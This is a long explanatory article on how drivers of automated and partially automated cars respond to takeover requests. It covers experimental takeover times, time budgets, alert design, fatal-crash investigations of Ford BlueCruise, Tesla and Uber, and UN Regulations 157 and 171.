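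The 25.7 seconds doesn't show how long this driver needed, because nothing was about to happen and the driver may have finished the paragraph first. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they are doing. A measured takeover time therefore depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they have to. Times measured without pressure are too pessimistic for emergencies, and a car has to convey urgency to get the faster response.

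### The average driver and the slow ones

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest pool of results, covering 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues still use those figures in their 2026 review. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how much time they were allowed.

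A car designed for a driver who takes 2.72 seconds would give a large share of drivers too little time, because takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Each of the 520 figures is itself a group average, and some people in each group took much longer. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, describe collisions as outliers in the distribution.

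Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, a strong correlation (0.82). So whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. A change that adds one second to the average may add two or three seconds for the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate a cause. The table gives the average difference in takeover time for each comparison.

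| Comparison | Change in takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of shorter | +1.35 s | No |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s | No |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s | No |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Yes |
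| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | No |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Yes |

Watching a film on a fixed screen delays a driver's takeover by about 0.3 seconds, while holding a phone delays it by about 1.3 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 38 metres in that extra second or so. This gives carmakers a reason to prefer that drivers use the built-in screen, which the car can also blank when it asks them to take over.

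The form of the request affects response time about as much as the phone does. A driver looking down at a tablet may not see a light on the dashboard, but will hear a tone or feel the seat vibrate. Adding more types of signal brings smaller gains. In one set of experiments that Liang and colleagues list, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone, 1.97 with sound added and 1.95 with sound and vibration.

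Traffic slows drivers because they have more to look at before they can choose a response. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, also in the 2026 review, young drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Findings on age are mixed. One study found that older drivers took 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones, Körber's study found no significant difference, and the meta-analysis found no consistent effect.

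*Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, concludes that fatigue mainly makes drivers control the car worse and doesn't delay their response much. If so, an experiment that recorded only takeover time would miss most of the harm.

*Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 articles, found that drivers tend to grow drowsier the longer the automation drives. Side tasks relieve the drowsiness, but drivers who were busy with one braked later and came closer to a collision. Under conditional automation, both boredom and side tasks thus make the takeover worse.

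### What simulators miss

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Participants in a simulator know they can't get hurt, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites research showing that the risks and the automation's behaviour in simulators differ from those on real roads. Real drivers of partially automated cars also often take over without being asked, so their response can't be timed from a request.

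Simulators could make drivers look either slower or faster than they are. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had reported, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But the drivers were presumably test drivers who watched the road and expected the system to fail, so their average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

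Almost every simulator experiment is biased in the other direction, toward faster takeovers, because people who come to a laboratory to test an automated car expect to have to do something. In the Delft experiment, drivers got nine requests, each within a minute, and the meta-analysis found that people are one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. An owner might go for months without a request and then get one in heavy rain.

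### How much time should the car give?

Liang and colleagues tabulate experiments in which researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In ten of these studies, Liang and colleagues calculate, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, leaving an average buffer of 6.00 seconds in the recommended budget. Most of the budget should therefore go to what happens after the driver's first input.

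The buffer may well be too small. In eight of those ten studies, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they had tried. Testing only 4 and 7 seconds can't show whether 12 would be better than 7.

An illustrative calculation shows how a few slow takeovers affect the time budget. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values bunch together and a few are much longer, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 0.6. The driver then needs another 4 seconds to manoeuvre, the smallest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate in one study in the 2026 review. The car is travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second.

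| Time budget | Distance covered | Drivers who have not yet responded | Drivers with less than 4 s left to manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 253 m | 4% | 38% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 1% | 7% |
| 15 s | 542 m | 0.1% | 0.7% |

For the middle row, a driver with a 10-second budget has to respond within 6 seconds to leave 4 for the manoeuvre. The natural logarithm of 6 / 2.5 is 0.875, which is 1.46 times the spread of 0.6, and about 7% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The budget is therefore too short for about 7 drivers in 100, compared with 1 in 100 if the manoeuvre is ignored.

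The result depends heavily on the spread. The experiments in the review typically show a sigma closer to 0.4, which would cut the 7% to about 1.4%. But each experiment tested fairly similar people in a single setting, while the drivers on a real motorway include the sleepy and the ill. Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time, which the example ignores. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the response time. Three more seconds of warning would therefore give the driver a little over two more seconds to manoeuvre.

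At 130 km/h, a car can't give a 10-second warning of something it detects 200 metres away. Gold and colleagues point out that sensor range limits the time budget, and therefore the speed at which the automation can safely drive. The car can announce a planned exit minutes ahead because it is on the map, but a wreck hidden behind another vehicle may leave it no choice about how much warning to give. The car can give the driver more time by slowing down as it issues the request. Braking steadily at 2 m/s², it would stop from 130 km/h in about 326 metres, less than the 361 metres it would cover in 10 seconds at full speed, although a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard.

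### Can the warning come too early?

According to Liang and colleagues, drivers overreact or crash when the time budget is too short. As the budget grows, the outcome improves, levels off and then slowly declines. A driver who gets a request long before the hazard is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, and may be less alert when the hazard arrives.

The rising side of this curve has much better support than the falling side. The review presents the shape as qualitative and calls for experiments to measure it. Its outcome measure combines safety, comfort and efficiency, and the decline seems to come mostly from comfort and efficiency. In one study it cites, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another, which tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, the researchers settled on 10 as acceptable because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. Speed also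 matters. A further study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Very short warnings can look good if reaction speed is the only measure. In *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles* (2021), 24 people played an online game in a simulator while the car drove itself. They reacted fastest with a 3-second warning, but they also felt a heavy workload.

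Because no single number suits everyone, Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget. The car would predict how long the driver will need in the current traffic, add a buffer, and time its request to match. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are well proven, but cameras that track the driver's gaze work less well in poor light, and measures of mental state are still experimental. If the car overestimates the driver's readiness, the request comes too late. An adaptive budget also can't lengthen the warning beyond what the sensors allow, so its main use may be to slow the car, or refuse to switch the automation on, when the driver seems unready.

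### Does it help to say why?

When an alert is only a tone and an icon, the driver knows to take over but still has to find out what is wrong. Including the reason in the alert could shorten that search, or it could use up time the driver needs for looking.

The clearest sign that naming the hazard helps drivers take over faster comes from *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers’ Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025). In a simulator, 31 drivers received four messages, each giving them 7 seconds to take over. Two mentioned an accident ahead, and two only urged the driver to slow down. Mentioning the accident cut takeover time by 0.88 seconds, from about 2.5 seconds.

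The true gain could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.6 seconds, and part of it may be an artefact of the experiment. When the message gave no reason, an experimenter pressed the brake to imitate a car slowing by itself, so those drivers may have seen less need to act. The participants were in their twenties, had no side task and drove on an empty road at about 50 km/h. They started braking or steering sooner, but this doesn't show that they did it better.

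Lee, Hong and colleagues, in *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations using multiple In-vehicle displays for takeover request*, tested 82 drivers in urgent situations and measured errors as well as time. Drivers performed best overall with spoken explanations, ahead of text on the instrument panel, and coloured lighting had little effect. Explanations on two displays worked better than on one or all three.

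The timing of a warning may matter more than its content. Wiehr and colleagues had 23 people play a puzzle game on a tablet while the simulated car drove towards roadworks. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks signalled them to take over. Some drives added a warning 15 seconds before the beep, some added a spoken reason, and some added both. Participants ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4.

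| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Early warning with the reason | 1.70 |
| Early warning without a reason | 1.87 |
| Reason straight after the beep | 2.83 |
| Beep only | 3.61 |

Both versions with an early warning did better than both versions without one, and adding a reason made no significant difference either way. One participant knew from the beep to take over but then forgot because the explanation was distracting. In English translation, the explanation is 35 words long, which would take about 14 of the driver's 15 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The study measured preference and workload but did not report takeover times, so it does not show which versions kept drivers safer.

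When a handover can be predicted well in advance, the car can request it in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 drivers approaching motorway exits. A three-stage request (information, then a warning, then a command) led drivers to look at the road and take over sooner than a single request did. The staged request helped most with drivers who would otherwise have waited for the command.

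How useful an explanation is also depends on what the driver can see. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing safety in conditionally automated driving*, recommend a plain warning when the hazard is in view, because extra graphics may draw the driver's eyes away from it. For a hidden hazard, such as a broken-down car beyond a bend, they recommend showing its direction and the time to collision. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that explanations help when people can use them faster than they can work out the answer themselves.

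Drivers can also feel better informed without being so. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) reports an online study of 225 people in which adding abstract information to the request raised participants' own ratings but did not improve their measured awareness of the situation.

All of this assumes that the reason the car gives is true, but a car that hands over because it has misread the road may well give a wrong one. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, gave 30 simulator drivers a voice assistant that was either always accurate or accurate only 67% of the time. Drivers with the accurate assistant took over faster, and they obeyed more of its requests when it gave reasons only if asked. The paper cites an older experiment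 on recognising targets, in which more information from an assistant gave the best results when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not.

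## Do drivers intervene in time on real roads?

Apart from one Mercedes system, the automated cars that Americans can buy are at most partially automated, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Drivers of partially automated cars may therefore have to step in without a takeover request. Evidence on how well they do this comes from recordings of ordinary drives and from crash investigations. The recordings include thousands of drivers who took over and almost none who should have and didn't. Those failures appear in the crash investigations, which leave out the many drives that ended safely.

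### Takeovers on ordinary drives

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from partial automation, covering 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each 20-second clip is centered on the moment the automation disengaged and combines video of the road with the car's record of its speed, pedals, steering and the vehicle ahead.

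In about 60% of the clips, the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light, which is weak evidence of how well the automation was handling the driving. Wang and Zhou excluded those clips and unclear cases, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was just keeping its lane or following traffic. Most involved braking or steering, and in 65.6% of those the driver started before the automation disengaged. The median head start was only 0.08 seconds, since pressing the brake commonly switches the automation off. Still, the order suggests that most of these drivers acted on their own judgement rather than in response to a disengagement.

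The researchers measured danger by time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 3 seconds. The measure assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so it can't predict what will happen once someone brakes.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. For takeovers with braking, average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

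That sounds worse than it is. If nobody brakes, time-to-collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, by more than

(closing speed)² / gap

In the example, this is 10² / 30, or 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes at a gentler 2.5 m/s² will match the other vehicle's speed with 10 metres to spare, but time-to-collision will keep falling for 1.2 seconds, to about 2.8 seconds, before it recovers. So even a driver who takes over in good time will often have a smaller margin just after taking over than just before.

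The takeovers that reviewers labelled "rapid closing" are more worrying. They made up 323 of the 749 that the researchers examined because the readings looked dangerous. Time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after 40% of them, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 m/s². In 97, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's data, appeared there late or didn't match the data. The driver had apparently noticed something the automation missed, though the recordings can't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault.

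Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after they took over, then applied it to the moments before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than it would have if it had braked as the model predicted. Adding this measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, but the result fits the idea that drivers step in when the car fails to slow down as they would.

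### What the clips leave out

Like a log of overrides, the collection mostly leaves out cases in which nobody stepped in. A driver who kept looking at a phone until the car hit something might not appear in it, so the data can't be used to calculate the share of drivers who fail to take over.

Calculating that share would require a count of every occasion when a driver needed to intervene, including those when the driver didn't. The dataset has no such count and doesn't record the total distance driven with the automation on. It is also small for this purpose. If drivers failed to intervene in one of every 1,000 approaches as dangerous as the 323 rapid-closing ones, even a complete record of the same driving would probably contain no failures.

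The clips also can't show how many crashes the drivers prevented, because a car might or might not have braked on its own half a second later if the driver hadn't.

The drivers may also be unusual. The clips were recorded with equipment based on openpilot, open-source driving software that people add to their own cars. In about a third of the clips openpilot was controlling the car, and in the rest it only recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. The researchers recorded some of the drives themselves, and volunteers shared the others. People who install such a device and upload their drives probably know more than most drivers about what automation can't do.

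### Two crashes in which nobody braked

When an automated car crashes and nobody has tried to stop it, the car may have given no alert, given one too late, or given one that the driver didn't act on. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 that involve all three to some degree. It is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but can't make rules. In both crashes, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways if they keep watching the road.

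On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds before the crash. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

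Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit two cars stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the other was helping. Both drivers died. The Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and the NTSB estimates that its driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit. She had at most 5 seconds to see the stopped cars, and possibly less because a car ahead of her had just swerved around them. At 45 mph she would have had nearly 8 seconds.

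Neither of the Fords braked or steered away, and neither did their drivers. Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and needless braking on a motorway is dangerous. The owner's manual didn't mention this. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. The system requires high confidence that an obstacle is real, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current cameras and radar to reach that level for a stationary car at night and at motorway speed.

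The Philadelphia car's sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The NTSB thinks the signal probably came from the radar alone. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, and nobody knows whether it sounded. Drivers in simulators take more than two seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, so the warning would have made no difference.

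The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car itself had started braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) from the Honda, it would have hit it at about 39 mph instead of 74. By one study's estimates, that would have reduced the chance of a serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

### The monitor that watched the driver

BlueCruise monitors its fallback, the driver, with a camera on the steering column that tracks where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car gives an alert. The alerts become more insistent if the driver doesn't look back at the road, and eventually the car slows down. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before.

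So the alerts about the drivers came early enough. The San Antonio driver seems to have obeyed them, since each would have stopped only when he looked up. But he then looked away again. Before the crash he was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

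A glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds usually reset the alert timer. Under that rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car covers about 160 metres during each look away. A running total, as in a CUSUM chart, would avoid this because one brief glance wouldn't erase the time spent looking away before it.

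The European New Car Assessment Programme, which gives cars safety ratings, uses a rule closer to a running total. A car must respond when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and the count resets only after the driver watches the road for a full 2 seconds. It isn't certain that this rule would have caught the San Antonio driver, because the car didn't save a continuous record of his gaze between the alerts. The NTSB puts his known looks away at 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30. But the first look began before those 30 seconds, so the documented total within them is nearer 10 to 13 seconds, which is still at least a third of the time.

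Brief glances at the road may be enough only when drivers expect trouble. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people briefly watched driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stationary car.

In Philadelphia the monitor made a different mistake. It recorded the driver as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds, but an image from its camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The monitor consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen.

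### Alerts that drivers miss or get used to

Ford had evidence years earlier that drivers overlook warnings. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential documents that Ford later gave to regulators. In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, the hands-free system of its rival General Motors. 80% of them missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but noticed the later ones. In 2019, Ford tested its own system, then still in development, on a California highway. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take over, 10% of drivers didn't respond to the first prompts, and 60% of drivers in the study wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back if it drifted out of its lane.

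Both companies dispute that these results apply to what they sell. Ford told the newspaper that it had since refined the dashboard graphics and messages, and that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. General Motors said that the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system. Their objections are reasonable, and a flashing light alone is a poor alert. But, as in the simulator experiments, the participants were probably more alert than owners are, so 10% may be too low.

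Drivers can also get used to frequent warnings. In one study cited by the NTSB, drivers using partial automation that requires hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. At 60 mph that is about one every three minutes, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver used Tesla's Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

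The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, later examined 956 reported crashes in a larger study of Autopilot, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
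| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

An attentive driver wouldn't have needed an alert in the 211 frontal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence and did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings, and in April 2024 the agency opened another investigation into whether the fix worked.

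In the 111 accidental switch-offs, drivers made a different mistake by believing that the car was still steering. The opposite belief may be harmful too. The Wall Street Journal describes a Ford pickup that hit a guardrail near Toledo, Ohio. The driver blamed the automation, but Ford said its data showed that the automation had been off for at least 20 seconds and the accelerator was fully pressed. Without the car's data, an investigator would have had only the driver's account.

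### Alerts that come too late

Some alerts don't give the driver a chance to intervene. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is more capable than Autopilot but also needs constant supervision, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it also introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and alert the driver.

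In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and on 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those the agency had reviewed, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

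Tesla started work on an improved monitor in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. AP (2026) reports more strongly that Tesla told regulators those three would not have occurred. Either way, the other six might have happened even with the update. In 2025 Tesla announced a way of processing camera data that it said removes the problem of glare. NHTSA said in March that it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

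The upgrade widened the investigation from about 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million, and NHTSA added six more recent incidents for analysis. The agency suspects there are others, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify every crash in which FSD was on. Land Line reports that the analysis could end with a recall or a finding of no defect. It also found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

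The delay before an alert can also be deliberate, as it was in the Uber crash of March 2018. The self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detected her |
| 5.6 s to 1.2 s | The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and dropped her earlier movements from its predictions each time the label changed |
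| 1.2 s | The software identified an emergency, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid false alarms. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the car didn't alert the operator until the delay was over, and the operator had been watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had programmed the car to sound the alert and slow gently, instead of braking hard, when it was too late to avoid a collision by braking. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

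The car was travelling at about 43 mph and hit her at 39. If it had braked at 7 m/s², the hardest Uber allowed, as soon as the software identified the emergency, it would have slowed to roughly 15 mph before impact, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. The same worry about false alarms led Ford to make its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, with similar consequences.

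### Stopped vehicles again

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, the software behind the dataset of takeovers, and into about 30,000 devices that comma.ai sells to run it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the five crashes, all into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane, killed three people and injured 11. The agency's early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

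In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota with a comma device hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway. comma.ai reported that the device appears to have been running third-party software. Even if that is right, the company may have little control over what its devices do on the road, because anyone can modify open-source software. NHTSA also quotes the company's advertising, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already have", although the small print tells drivers to stay alert.

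The investigation doesn't undermine the takeover data, since in most of the clips openpilot was only recording. But the rapid-closing clips and these crashes may well have started the same way, with a car that didn't slow for a vehicle ahead, and ended differently depending on whether the driver was looking.

The table sorts the cases by what the driver could have heard or seen. An alert about the road or the automation warns of a collision or failing cameras, while an alert about the driver is only a reminder to watch the road.

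| Case | Alert about the road or the automation | Alert about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 2024 | None known | 29 s and 8 s before impact |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Requested in the last 0.2 s | 26 s before impact |
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | None, or immediately before impact | Not reported |
| Uber, 2018 | 0.2 s before impact | None |

None of these drivers received a timely warning of the hazard itself, so more insistent alerts would have done little for them. They needed the car to detect the hazard sooner, or a monitor that kept their eyes on the road. More insistent alerts would help people like the participants in Ford's studies, who missed a timely warning.

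Ford puts the responsibility on drivers. In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes the company as saying that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that Ford has repeatedly said BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and doesn't replace the driver's attention. The NTSB agrees that the drivers' inattention was the main cause of both crashes. But it also says that the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting system contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

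### Are supervised cars safer overall?

A few crashes can't show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous, because people crash without it too. The best comparison that the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. She compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. After she controlled for factors such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The institute concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

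Earlier research had found that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking prevent crashes. So a buyer comparing a new car with partial automation to an old car without those features may be right to expect fewer crashes, but the automated steering has little to do with it.

The study does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. It compares cars by their equipment, and owners may seldom have used the automation. If they used it for a fifth of their miles and it prevented a quarter of the crashes in those miles, the overall crash rate would fall by only 5%, which is hard to detect. The cars were from the 2013 to 2019 model years, before BlueCruise existed. Newer systems may drive better, but the NTSB cites evidence that drivers do other things more often when a system steers for longer without interruption.

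Companies prefer to cite miles driven. The Wall Street Journal quotes Ford as saying that it has "safely enabled more than half a billion miles of travel", and that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. Ford has reported to regulators three fatal crashes, with at least four deaths, in which its automation was suspected to be on. That is roughly 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a US average of a little over one. However, Ford's BlueCruise works hands-free only on motorways, which are much safer per mile than other roads, so this comparison doesn't show whether the system is safer than unassisted driving.

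The count of crashes is also unreliable. US manufacturers must report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash, but only if they find out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The data Ford's cars sent back didn't include whether the airbags had gone off.

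Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers, and Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from the cars themselves, which notify the company automatically. Ranking manufacturers by these numbers would mostly favor those whose cars don't report their own crashes.

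## What happens if no one responds to the car's alert?

In both BlueCruise crashes, the car relied on its driver to notice a stopped vehicle. A conditionally automated car lets the driver look away, so its designers have to assume that some drivers won't respond to an alert at all, perhaps because they are asleep or ill. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for this situation and covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation took effect in 2021, and a UN treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

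### From the first warning to a standstill

Regulation 157's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". If the car encounters something it could not have known about in advance, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The table is for a car that travels at 130 km/h until it has to stop.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
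|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, blanks any film or game on its own screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

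The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre, apart from brief jolts to rouse the driver. For an event on the map, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, which in this example means at least 524 metres ahead.

Regulation 157 sets a minimum wait of 10 seconds before the car begins to stop, but no general maximum. After a severe fault, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. In the earlier illustration of takeover times, about 1 driver in 100 had still not responded after 10 seconds, and under the regulation the car would begin to stop for that driver.

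The driver isn't expected to deal with sudden hazards. The car must be able to stop short of a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, and the manufacturer must base the top speed on the sensors' range. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 metres. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary.

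After a takeover request, holding the wheel ends the automation only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The off switch needs protection against accidental use, and the car must signal every deactivation. These two rules address the mistake behind the 111 Autopilot crashes in which drivers unknowingly switched off the steering.

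If the car stops by itself, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine. This is latching, as with Citigroup's price control.

The car also checks whether the driver can take over. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. Otherwise it looks for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a request. A driver who fell asleep just after the last sign could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car began to brake (30 before the warning, 15 during it and 10 after the request), and another 9 while it stopped. At 130 km/h that is more than 2 kilometres. This is much less dangerous than the distance suggests,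 because the car is meant to monitor the road the whole time.

### When the driver is supposed to be watching

Partially automated cars have a different set of rules, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The driver remains responsible throughout, and the alerts are about the driver. The table gives the latest times by which the car must act when travelling above 10 km/h.

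| Latest time | Driver looks away | Driver takes hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | Request to hold the wheel |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | |
| 13 s | Order to take control at once | |
| 15 s | | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 18 s | Car begins to bring itself to a stop | |
| 25 s | | Car begins to bring itself to a stop |

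The car may wait another 5 seconds before the first hands-on request if it can see that the driver is watching the road.

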